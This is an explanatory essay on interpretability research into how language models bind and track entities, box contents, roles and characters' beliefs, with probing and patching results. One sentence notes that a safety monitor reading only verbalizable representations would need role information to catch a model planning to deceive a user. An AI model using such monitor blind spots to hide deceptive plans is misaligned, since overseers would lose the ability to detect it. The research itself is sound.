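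The continuous region of tags causes difficulties for both views. Tags from outside the normal range still work if they are far enough apart, even though they don't correspond to "first", "second" or any other place in a list. We would expect this of labels. But ordinary labels are either the same or different, while tags get harder to tell apart as they get closer together. A descriptivist can explain this, because a vague description such as "roughly the tenth person mentioned" fits several people. A direct test would give Ann and her pie an unusual tag and then ask the model who was the second person in the text. If it still answered "Ann" and still linked her to pie, the tag would be working as a label, and the model would be getting her place in the text from something other than the tag.

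Even if the markers are labels, they may not label people. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple", two people share one fact, and a question about either leads to the same address. When a text lists what Alice eats and what she carries, her two facts have different addresses. When Zhou rearranged such texts, steering worked much better with addresses chosen by the new order of the facts. A mental file would keep both facts about Alice together, but these addresses lead to separate places in the text. Zhou measured only the vector after the question, so the vectors at the names may still contain markers for Alice and Bob themselves. A model has little need to keep a record of each person when the facts are fixed, since it can go back to the right sentence each time. It would need to do more if a later sentence changed a fact, such as which box an object is in.

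## Objects moved between boxes: how changes are tracked

Suppose a text puts a peach in Box 1 and later describes someone moving it to Box 3. A language model could update its vectors after every sentence, much as a reader might correct a mental note of what is in each box. It could also leave its record of the earlier sentences unchanged and work out where the peach is only when a question comes up. Work from 2021 seemed to support the first possibility, but newer experiments favour the second.

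### A record for everything mentioned

Linguists have long described understanding a text as keeping files. In *Discourse Referents* (1969), Lauri Karttunen concluded that a machine that could read a text and answer questions about it would have to keep a record for each individual in the text and add whatever the text states about that individual. One difficulty is knowing when to start a new record. "It is black" can follow "Bill has a car" but not "Bill doesn't have a car", so "a car" introduces what Karttunen calls a *discourse referent* only in the first case. A discourse referent need not correspond to anything real, since "Bill saw a unicorn" also introduces one.

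Irene Heim developed this into a theory in which each discourse referent has a file card. A phrase such as "a linguist" adds a card, and a later "she" or "the linguist" adds information to it. Zeevat's *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief* traces the metaphor back to Karttunen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) reports that Hans Kamp independently developed a theory very similar to Heim's in the early 1980s. A file card resembles a mental file, but these theories concern how sentences in a text build on each other. By analogy, a language model might have one record per object and revise that record sentence by sentence.

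### Beakers and rooms

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for records of objects' current states in BART and T5. Both models have an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes the continuation. One set of texts lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The researchers fine-tuned the models to predict the next instruction. They then trained a linear probe to identify a beaker's current contents from the encoder's vectors for the words that first described that beaker, such as "the first beaker has 2 green".

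The probe was right about 75.0% of the beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5. It was right about every beaker in a text only 7.6% of the time with BART and 14.3% with T5. Assuming that nothing had changed would give the right answer for 62.7% of the beakers, but never for every beaker in a text. The information about a beaker was mostly in the vectors from its own description, since vectors from the descriptions of other beakers were of little use.

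The researchers also used texts from a simple adventure game with rooms, doors and chests. On these texts, the probe got every fact right for 95% to 97% of objects and pairs of objects. The last mention of an object was more informative than the first. But vectors from mentions of another object worked almost as well, so the information was less tied to the object itself.

To test whether the models use this information, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of texts with the same initial description. One text ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They took the encoder's vectors for the first text and replaced those at the second beaker's description with the corresponding vectors from the second text. If the vectors represent the current contents, the decoder should treat both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with both being empty 75.4% of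 the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% when all the vectors came from one text. BART showed the same pattern with lower scores.

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) found that few of the beaker questions required the model to keep track of anything. Each instruction affects at most two beakers, so most of the tested beakers still had their initial contents. Another 24.9% had started with some liquid and were now empty, which a model can often infer from a single instruction to drain them. The probe's accuracy was 86.8% on these easy cases, but only 3.1% on the remaining 12.4%.

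The experiment with the replaced vectors also involved only drained beakers. It shows that a later instruction can affect the vectors at a beaker's initial description, but there is hardly any evidence that these vectors combined a beaker's earlier contents with a change to produce its new contents.

### The box task

Kim and Schuster designed a task with fewer shortcuts. A text describes seven boxes, each with up to three objects, and then up to 12 operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". The objects, such as books and rocks, don't usually belong in any particular box. No operation simply empties a box, so the last operation on a box is rarely enough to determine its contents.

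The researchers scored boxes whose contents had changed separately from the others. Of the models they tested without further training, only those in the GPT-3.5 series could track changes to a meaningful degree. OpenAI had trained these models on code as well as text, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) used the same task to test whether training on code explained the result. T5, an older model, also learned the task with fine-tuning and could apply it to objects that weren't in its training examples. But right answers alone don't show whether a model updates its record of a box after each operation or searches the whole text once it gets the question.

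### Waiting for the question

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared these two explanations in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, mainly using CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code. Suppose a text begins with the apple in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. A watch is then put into Box 1, the apple is moved there too, and the text ends with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained probes on the vector at this final "the", just before the model names the first object.

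One set of probes classified each object as being in one of the seven boxes or "not present". Its accuracy on objects that the text mentions stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. Another set classified only whether each object was in the box that the question was about. Its accuracy reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The final vector therefore contains much information about Box 1 but little about where everything else is. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 gave similar results.

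The 0.9 figure overstates how well the second set of probes worked. Most objects in a text are not in the box in question, so a probe can often be right by answering "no". These probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they identified as being in the box were actually there.

It also makes sense that the final vector is mostly about Box 1, since the model is about to list the box's contents. An updated record might be earlier, for example at "Box 1" in the last sentence that changed its contents. But probes that Tang and colleagues trained on the box numbers in those sentences identified only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects the probes placed there were correct. The current contents seem to become readable mainly after the question has named the box.

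At the final token, probes read the final contents and the contents before the last change best in about the same layers. If the model went through the changes in order there, using a later layer for each one, the earlier contents should have appeared in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant sentences in parallel and doesn't compute each intermediate state.

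Transformers can learn to combine changes in stages. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to predict the order of a few objects after a series of shuffles. One method the models learned combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. For four shuffles a₁ to a₄, this means computing

(a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

Each step doubles the number of shuffles combined, so eight shuffles need only three steps. Another method first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. With either method, intermediate vectors can contain the combined effect of several shuffles without containing the order of the objects at any point. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation here either.

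Tang and colleagues suspect that models in the box task don't combine changes in stages because the operations name the objects. All the words the model might need are already in the text, so it only has to select the right ones.

### How objects enter and leave a box

Adding an object to a box works much like binding Ann to pie. The model treats "Put the watch into Box 1" similarly to "The peach is in Box 1". It matches the box number in the question with the same number earlier in the text, then uses information about position to find the object. The model uses largely different attention heads for the two kinds of sentence when it links the object to the box, but it uses the same directions to pass on the object's position. So the watch becomes another object linked to Box 1, and the model doesn't need to revise an existing list of the box's contents.

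Removing an object is harder to study, because success means the model doesn't name that object. Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without a removal sentence. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text as possible next words, but it raised the removed object's score the least, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell, though by less, when the question was about a different box.

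The researchers could read from the removal sentence that an object had been taken out of a particular box, both at the word for the object and at the box number. To find out which of these the model uses, they erased the information from one place at a time. For a probe with a single direction w, erasing it from a vector h means computing

new h = h − (h·w / w·w)w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (0, 1), removing the part of h along w leaves the new vector (3, 0). The actual probes had three directions, one each for objects that were never in the box, objects that were in it now and objects that had been removed, but the principle is the same.

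Erasing the information at the object's word made the model include the removed object in its answer again, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model seems to mainly use a tag that marks the object as removed without specifying the box. It also doesn't keep a running record of these tags, since probes on later sentences could barely detect earlier removals. This shortcut works in the original task because each text has only one object of each kind, and objects are removed only from the box they are in.

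### The second pill

Suppose that a text puts a pill in Box 0, and a jar and another pill in Box 3. The next sentence is "Remove the pill from Box 0", and the question is what Box 3 contains. The answer is the jar and the pill. If the model had a separate record for each box, the removal would affect only the record for Box 0. A tag that suppresses "pill" everywhere should instead make the model leave out the second pill. With invented numbers, the scores for Box 3 might look like this:

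| Possible answer | Score for being in Box 3 | Effect of the removal tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| jar | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| pill | 5 | −4 | 1 |

If the model names only objects that score above 3, it answers "jar". Cancelling the tag brings the pill back up to 5.

Tang and colleagues tested this prediction and two similar ones, with 300 texts for each. In the texts where the error occurred, they also tried cancelling the tag one layer at a time. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object, and how many of these errors they corrected by cancelling the tag at the best layer.

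| Text | CodeLlama-13B: errors | Corrected | Llama-3.1-70B: errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a pill from Box 0 when Box 3 has one too | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Removes the hat from Box 0 when it is in Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it into Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The two-pill case is the fairest test. A person told to remove the hat from the wrong box might also assume the writer made a mistake, and take it out of Box 3. In the peach case, the model has to apply two operations in the right order, which probably explains why cancelling the tag helped CodeLlama less. The 50% for Llama comes from only a few texts, because the larger model almost never made this error.

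The corrections are good evidence that the tag causes many of the errors, but cancelling it isn't a general solution. If the question were about Box 0, the same intervention would tend to put the pill back in the answer, even though it had been removed. A general solution would have to attach the removal to one box.

The mechanism is also clearest in CodeLlama, which is bad at the task. In the format used for most of the experiments, it listed a box's contents correctly in 5.1% of cases after one change to that box, or 12.6% without empty boxes. For many of the tests, the researchers therefore used only texts where the first object it named was correct. Llama-3.1-70B, given two worked examples, was correct 91.3% of the time after one change and 57.3% after seven. Llama's lower error rates in the table may mean that it relies less on the tag. Even in CodeLlama, the removed object fell further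 in the ranking when the question was about the correct box, so the model probably also has a weaker mechanism that depends on the box.

CodeLlama and Llama-3.1 were released in 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better. A model that reasons in writing can also list the contents of each box after every step, which gives it an updated record in the text whether or not its vectors contain one.

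### Swapping the rabbit and the sock

A tag on an object's word can't help if the operation doesn't name the object. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The next sentence swaps the items in two boxes, R and S, and the question is what Box R contains. The model could form the new pairs as soon as it reads about the swap. It could also keep the original pairs, with their binding IDs, and apply the swap when it gets the question:

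R → S, S → R, T → T

The model would then convert the binding ID for Box R into the one for Box S and retrieve the object that the text originally paired with Box S, the sock.

Activation patching supports this second account. Information about the sock travelled directly from its original mention to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had formed a complete set of new pairs by the end of the swap sentence, patching the vector there should have changed the answers about all the boxes involved, but it mainly affected the answer about one. Patching the vector where the model gives its answer had a stronger and more consistent effect.

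Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they kept 38 of the 672 heads and replaced the output of the others with averages. The model still ranked the right object first among the three 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% when they kept 38 random heads instead. In a larger Gemma and two small Llama models, keeping 40 to 83 heads gave accuracies of 71% to 91%.

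One group of heads seems to select a location in the text. The researchers copied these heads' attention pattern from a second text, in which the answer was in the first pair instead of the second. This strongly raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original text. In a control, they copied the pattern from a text with different objects in the same arrangement. The score of that text's answer, "egg", hardly changed. Copying the pattern therefore transfers a location in the text, not the object there.

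The models differ in how they match binding IDs. When the researchers changed the ID in the query of these heads in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, attention often moved to the other pair. Changing the IDs in the keys at the boxes and objects had a similar effect, but making both changes together largely cancelled the effect. In the two Llama models, changing the keys had a much larger effect than changing the query, and the two changes didn't cancel out.

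These results are consistent with the removal tag. In both studies, the model leaves the original sentences' information in place and applies the changes when it gets the question, an agreement Oh and Demberg note. A model can usually handle a removal by suppressing a word, but to follow a swap it must distinguish the boxes. The rebinding circuit shows that some models can apply a change to particular boxes, but the study didn't test whether they do this for removals.

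It also leaves open how models handle changes that depend on each other. Suppose the text swaps the contents of Box R with those of Box S, and then those of S with those of Box T. The rabbit is now in Box T. To find it from the original pairs, the model has to go from T to S and then to R. If it applied only the last swap, it would answer "sock". Oh and Demberg found similar results with more boxes and an additional distractor swap, but their main experiments involve a single swap. A model might follow a long chain more efficiently by updating its record after each swap, as some people would.

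### Why the beakers looked different

The 2021 results differ from the newer ones partly because the models are designed differently. The encoders in BART and T5 can attend to later words, so the vectors at a beaker's initial description can reflect a later instruction to drain it. CodeLlama, Llama and Gemma process text from left to right, so later text that moves the peach can't change the vector at its first mention.

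The experiment with the drained beakers couldn't work in a left-to-right model. The two texts were identical up to their last instruction, so the vectors at the second beaker's description would be identical too, and swapping them would change nothing.

But a left-to-right model could still keep an updated record at later words, storing the contents of Box 1 each time the text changes them and retrieving the latest version when the question comes. Tang and colleagues looked for such records and found little sign of them, which reflects what the models learned to do rather than a limit of their design. The contrast with the 2021 findings is also smaller than it first appears, because the beaker probe almost always failed when it had to combine an earlier state with a change.

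### What is left of the file

In these experiments, the vectors for an object include outdated information, and the model combines it with later changes when it needs an answer. This counts against the idea that a model stores a list of current facts about each object and revises it as the text goes on. If the peach has moved from Box 1 to Box 3, we can't work out what its earlier vectors contain from a list of what is true of it now. We would at least need to know which facts had appeared by that point in the text.

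A descriptivist can accept this by using descriptions of the past. "The object that was in Box S at the start" still fits the sock after the swap, and the rebinding circuit seems to find the sock in much this way. A defender of mental files can reply that a file doesn't have to be in one place, and that the original mention, its binding ID and the later changes together function as one. That is possible, but it gives up what made files seem like a good explanation, which was having a single record that is up to date whenever the model uses it.

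The two pills are a problem for both views. They have different descriptions, because one was in Box 0 and the other in Box 3, and they should have separate files. But a tag that suppresses "pill" everywhere doesn't distinguish them, so at least in removals, CodeLlama often tracks the word rather than the particular object. Llama-3.1-70B left out the second pill in only 27% of the texts, so it usually does distinguish the two, but we don't yet know how.

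## Characters in a story: two people at one position, and what each believes

In the box experiments, a model kept information about one object in several places, but a single place can also hold information about several people. In *Slot Machines*, Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey had a model read about eight characters in a row, with four sentences about each that imply one of 15 traits, such as brave, organised or calm. George, for example, keeps smooth river stones in his pockets and rolls them between his fingers in meetings.

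The researchers saved the vector at the end of each sentence, from a middle layer of Qwen3-32B. They needed a probe that could find the same trait in more than one form, because "brave" might look different in the vectors for a brave character and in the vectors for whoever comes next. Their probe has four classifiers, each of which scores all 15 traits. It also has a router for each place in the list of characters, which sets how much each classifier counts:

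score(trait) = w₁s₁(trait) + w₂s₂(trait) + w₃s₃(trait) + w₄s₄(trait)

Suppose Alice is brave, Bob is calm, and the model has just read a sentence about Bob. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the first classifier gives "calm" 5 points and "brave" none, while the second does the opposite. For Bob, the router puts a weight of 0.9 on the first classifier and 0.1 on the second, so "calm" wins by 4.5 to 0.5. For Alice, the weights are reversed and "brave" wins, so the probe has read both people's traits from the same vector.

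The classifiers in the probe had no assigned roles, but after training, one specialised in the character that the text was describing and another in the character just before. The probe was nearly perfect for the current character and good for the previous one, but much worse for characters further back, except for the first in the list. Over all characters and positions, its accuracy was 29.7% with one classifier, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing.

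The weights of the two specialised classifiers had a correlation of only 0.11, so the direction for "the current character is brave" is almost unrelated to the direction for "the previous character is brave". The model doesn't just add Alice's traits to Bob's in a shared code, which would make it impossible to tell which traits belonged to whom.

### Which questions each encoding answers

To find out whether the model uses both encodings, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to short lists of characters, each with a one-word trait. In one list, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny and David is brave, in that order. One question was who came after Alice. In a second list, Alice and Carol swapped places, so David came after Alice. Bogdan and Lindsey copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into the run on the first. Those two sentences have the same words in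 both lists but follow different characters. Copying the activations made the model more likely to answer "David" and less likely to answer "Bob", so the model uses the record of the previous character to work out the order.

The model also uses this record to determine whether neighbouring characters have opposite traits. When the researchers edited Bob's vector so that the previous character's trait recorded there conflicted with Bob's own, the model became more likely to report a conflict.

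The model's answers to other questions depended only on the current-character encoding. When the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, changing the vectors in Alice's sentence changed the answer, but changing the record of Alice in Bob's sentence had almost no effect. The same was true when the question was which character was tall, even though a probe can decode the answer from either sentence.

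The near-orthogonal directions may explain why information can be present but unused. Suppose that (1, 0) encodes "the current character is tall" and (0, 1) encodes "the previous character is tall". An attention head with the query (1, 0) for a tall character gets a match of 1 at Alice's sentence and 0 at Bob's, where the fact that Alice is tall is stored a second time as (0, 1). That head can't detect the second copy, although a researcher can train a probe on any direction. The model doesn't need the copy, because the same fact is available at Alice's own sentence.

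### When two people share one word

The model can't always get the facts about each person from a separate sentence. Bogdan and Lindsey tested "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," where the answer to what Bob prepares is drinks. The vectors at "Alice prepares" can't include the food because it comes later, so the model has to link both people to the food at the word "food" or just after it, and keep track of who prepares it.

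Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Chance was 50% because the researchers counted only answers that named one of the two objects. Much larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1, also often made mistakes. A model could score 75% without understanding the sentence, by storing one of the two links at each object and guessing the other. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the newest models in the test, succeeded most consistently.

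Most models were almost always right when four separate sentences stated the same facts. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person comes after the food and can have a separate link to it. The difficulty therefore seems to come from storing two links in one place, not from the number of facts.

We don't know how the newer models manage it. They might store "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes" as two combined codes at "food", or they might put one of the links on the next token. All the models had to answer immediately, whereas a model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem by first splitting the sentence into simpler ones.

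### Who treated whom?

"Alice prepares food" and "Bob prepares food" differ by one word, but "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same words. A method that lists the concepts in a vector would give the same list for both doctor and lawyer sentences unless it also recorded who treated whom. This matters for a proposal about which parts of its internal state a model can put into words.

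Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose that Anthropic's Claude models have a small set of internal representations that they can report, reason with and hold in mind when instructed, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory about which brain activity is available to consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives planning a shopping trip as an example of brain activity that people can access, and controlling their breathing as an example of activity that they mostly can't.

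To find these representations, the researchers calculate how a small change to a vector in a middle layer affects the model's final vectors, at the same token and later ones. They average this over a thousand texts to get a matrix J, much as Hernandez and colleagues did for single relations such as a musician's instrument. A second matrix U, which the model already uses to choose its next word, converts the result into a score for each word. Leaving out a rescaling step, this gives:

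word scores = U·J·vector

Each word has its own direction in the middle layer. The verbalizable part of a vector is the closest match to it that combines only a small number of these directions, typically at most 25.

The verbalizable part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variation in the vectors for different concepts, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model thought of a sport and then named it. Swapping the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made it answer "Rugby". When only the verbalizable parts of two concepts' vectors were swapped, the new concept was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when only the remaining parts were swapped.

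Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the verbalizable part also records roles, which the earlier work had left open. A safety monitor that reads only this part would need roles to distinguish a model planning to deceive a user from a user planning to deceive a model. They used sets of four sentences like these and asked each model who had treated someone:

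| Sentence | Doctor's role | log(P(doctor) / P(lawyer)) |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | gives treatment | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | gives treatment | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | receives treatment | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | receives treatment | −2.38 |

A positive number means the model prefers "doctor" and a negative one "lawyer", so the model gets all four right. The doctor comes first in one sentence of each kind, so word order doesn't reveal the answer. The researchers used 2,400 sentences per model and trained probes to read a person's role from the vector at the end of the sentence.

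| What the probe could use | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| The vector without its verbalizable part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| A random part with the same number of dimensions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| The verbalizable part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The models clearly encode who treated whom, but the word directions capture almost none of that information. More flexible probes didn't change this. However, the high scores depend on training and testing the probe on the same pair of people. A probe trained on other pairs did worse than chance at the end of the sentence, even when given the whole vector. It had probably learned to recognise something like "the doctor acted" rather than a general marker for whoever acts.

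In these models, the verbalizable part may also fall short of a "bag of concepts", because many of its strongest words were grammatical terms, such as "noun" and "Passive", or meaningless fragments. The method may not have captured the doctor and the lawyer well, and Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied much larger models.

Dawlah and colleagues pushed vectors along a direction for a person's role. In the Gemma models, this changed whom the model named, but it affected the contrast between the two roles no more than pushing along a direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence did. This result is hard to interpret because the push may have been too weak. In a separate check, the same kind of editing failed to replace one person with another.

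They also removed the ten strongest word directions at the person's name. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, this reduced accuracy about roles from 99% to 74%, although the model could still match the people to their professions. Removing random directions caused almost no such drop. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles. So in at least one model, the verbalizable part helps with roles, even though a probe can barely detect roles in it. The researchers suggest repeating the comparison with natural language autoencoders, which describe vectors in sentences instead of single words.

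### Bob's jar and Carla's cup

To answer a question about a character's belief, a model must track both whose belief it is and what it is about. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied simple stories in which, for example, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the model is told to answer "unknown" if a character hasn't seen what went into a container.

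The researchers propose that the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of mention, much like binding IDs. It then gathers the numbers at each drink:

| Word | Whose drink, and in what | Stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| beer | first character, first container | "first drink" |
| coffee | second character, second container | "second drink" |

The middle column works as an address. To answer a question about what Carla believes the cup contains, the model puts "second character, second container" at the final token as a pointer. Attention matches this pointer to the address and retrieves "second drink". The model then uses "second drink" as another pointer to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a *lookback*. They suggest that models learn this method because the question comes after the story, so it helps to leave addresses in the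 story that many possible questions could use.

Activation patching supports this account. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The question is still about Carla's cup, so the right answer is "coffee" in the original story and "tea" in the second. The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the second story into the original one. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, vectors from after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", because the model had already retrieved that word when it processed the second story. But vectors from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At that stage, the vector contains a pointer to the first drink, which in the original story is Bob's beer.

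If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer is "first character, second container", which matches neither address. The lack of a match fits the correct answer, "unknown". An address with only the container would lead to "coffee", which is in the cup, but Bob doesn't know that.

The answer changes if the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Prakash and colleagues think the model marks this added sentence with another identifier and looks back to it to bring in information about Carla. Replacing the vectors at this sentence changed the answer up to layer 23, and replacing those at the question changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both were replaced, as expected if one place held the address and the other held the pointer. It is less certain what the model retrieves in this step, but the evidence is consistent with it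 being Carla's number in the order of characters.

The researchers found similar mechanisms in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They ran the patching experiments only on stories where the model answered correctly, so the results explain how models succeed at the task but not how they fail. A character in these stories may not know what is in a container but never has a false belief about it.

### Blue for Anna, red in reality

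Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied false beliefs, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for a few directions in the model's vectors along which copying values from one text to another would change the model's answer. Directions that controlled the answer about Anna's belief also controlled the answer about the real colour, with 87% to 95% of their full effect in three models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. These directions seem to encode a colour without indicating whether it is a belief or a fact.

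The researchers found that the colour the model reports depends instead on directions at the end of the question. Suppose the model would normally complete "The cup is" with "red". They took a separate text that stated a belief about another object, such as a green bowl, and copied a few directions from its end. The model then answered "blue", the belief given in its own text, and never "green". The copied directions therefore made the model report a belief, but didn't determine which one. This worked in every case they tested. Removing the directions for belief from OLMo-2-7B while it processed ordinary text cut its accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to 0%.

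A probe can nevertheless detect from the vector at a colour word whether the colour describes reality or a character's belief. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it did so perfectly in nearly every layer. As with the record of Alice in Bob's sentence, the vector contains this information, but the directions that control the colour don't depend on it.

A text can also imply what someone believes without stating it. If Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but missed a later coat of red, she presumably thinks it is blue. When Steele and colleagues changed which coat she had seen, the model changed its answer about 99% of the time. In two base models, the directions that controlled stated beliefs also largely controlled these implied ones, so these models seem to store the colour in much the same way whether the text states the belief or implies it.

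### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

A cup can also have a different colour in a painting, in the past or in an imagined situation. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier treated all of these, along with beliefs, as *mental spaces* that a text sets up and fills with information. Formal theories of meaning usually treat them separately because they follow different logical rules. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, July 2026) tested whether language models also separate them.

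They trained a set of eight directions to switch the model between the real colour and, say, the colour in a hypothetical situation. They then used the same directions for beliefs, paintings and the past, and compared the results with those for random directions:

transfer = (switches on the new type − switches with random directions) / (switches on the original type − switches with random directions)

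For example, if the directions work every time on the original type and 82% of the time on a new one, while random directions work 33% of the time, the transfer score is 0.49/0.67 = 0.73. Qwen2.5-3B's average score was also 0.73, while Pythia-2.8B scored 0.89 and Falcon3-3B 0.71. The researchers had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. Directions trained on paintings transferred less well than the others. The models may still represent each situation differently within the shared directions, and probes could distinguish broad types, such as temporal and fictional ones.

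Beliefs weren't especially separate from the other types, but none of the texts used two expressions for the same thing, so the experiment didn't test one way in which beliefs differ. Expressions for the same person are usually interchangeable when we talk about the past, but not always when we talk about what someone believes or wants. For example, Gagarin's neighbour wants to meet him but not "the first person in space".

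The researchers also gave the models a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, directions trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed the recipient it gave. Other directions changed the recipient every time and the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B. A researcher could therefore correctly identify the colour a model will report without knowing which colour it will use in an inference.

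These are small models reading very regular sentences. Simple directions computed from averages worked no better than random ones, so the results depend on directions the researchers trained for the purpose. Steele and colleagues took precautions against finding directions the model doesn't normally use, but nobody has yet tested the shared mechanism on natural stories.

### Attributes without owners

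Suppose a researcher probes the vector at the end of Bob's sentence and gets the list "tall, cool". Read as a description of one person, the list may fit nobody, because Alice is tall and Bob is cool. Under the cluster theory's scoring rule with equal weights, each gets half the points, and the list refers to neither. But the model can keep track of both characters, so the list must have left something out.

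A descriptivist can restore the description by writing "the current character is cool and the previous one is tall". The two encodings support this version because they record a trait together with the character's place in the text. But the description is no longer a simple list of attributes, since it would also have to include who filled which container for Bob and Carla, and who treated whom for the doctor and the lawyer.

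Beliefs make the problem worse. A list of facts associated with Anna's cup might contain both "blue" and "red", which can't both be true of a cup with only one color. Adding "according to Anna" to "blue" removes the contradiction, but the description then mentions Anna, so something must already determine who Anna is. It also matters which cup her belief is about. Even if a blue cup in the next room fits her belief better, her false belief is still about the red cup in front of her.

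The models may have a way to keep the cup the same while its colour changes. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the vector for an object in a particular situation was close to a sum:

object in a situation ≈ part for the object + part for the situation

This accounted for 92% to 95% of the variation in the vectors compared. The part for the cup stays the same in Anna's belief and in reality, as a mental file would if only one entry changed. But that part may encode no more than the word "cup". A better test would add the blue cup in the next room and ask the model where the cup Anna has in mind is. If the model gave the red cup's location, it would be tracking which cup her belief is about rather than which cup best fits that belief.

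## Putting an activation vector into English

A sentence can record what a list of attributes leaves out, such as who treated whom or which character believes the cup is blue. English might therefore capture more of an activation vector than a few probes do. To find out how much, researchers at Anthropic trained one model to describe vectors in words and a second model to rebuild each vector from its description alone. The rebuilt vectors are fairly close to the originals. But the descriptions often contain names, and a description that includes Diana's name is poor evidence that a model represents her by description.

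### Diana, one layer at a time

An older method produces descriptions without rebuilding the vector. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) had models describe their own vectors. The researchers write a prompt that pairs names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ends with a placeholder, x. They replace the vector at x with one saved from a different text, and the model continues the pattern by describing whatever the new vector stands for.

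They tried this on Vicuna-13B with the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", taking the vector at "Wales" from one layer after another.

| Layer | Description, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title of queens and queens consort |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961–1997), the first wife of Prince Charles |

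The model seems to start from the last word of the phrase and take in the earlier words through the layers. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, noticed the same backwards order with other names. They also point out that "Diana" alone could be a first name or the Roman goddess of the hunt, so the model needs the rest of the phrase to identify the person. Up to layer 5, the descriptions fit a country or a title that several women have held. The first description that fits only one person also contains her name.

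The description at layer 6 may include facts that the vector at layer 6 doesn't contain. After the replacement, the remaining layers keep processing the vector and can add facts about Diana from the model's training, as they would at any mention of her. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this. But nothing more can come from the original text, because the model can no longer attend to it.

Hernandez and colleagues couldn't extract the name of a company's CEO from GPT-J's vector for the company with any linear method. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried a linear probe, which was right only 5.0% of the time. But when they inserted the company's vector into a prompt about its CEO, GPT-J gave the right name 47.8% of the time, though they counted a success if inserting the vector at any one layer worked. The vector might contain the CEO's name in a form that linear methods can't read. Or it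 might only identify the company, with later layers retrieving the CEO's name.

### There and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) added a step that turns the English back into an activation vector. A *natural language autoencoder* is a pair of models that both start as copies of the model under study. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but uses English text in place of the list of features.

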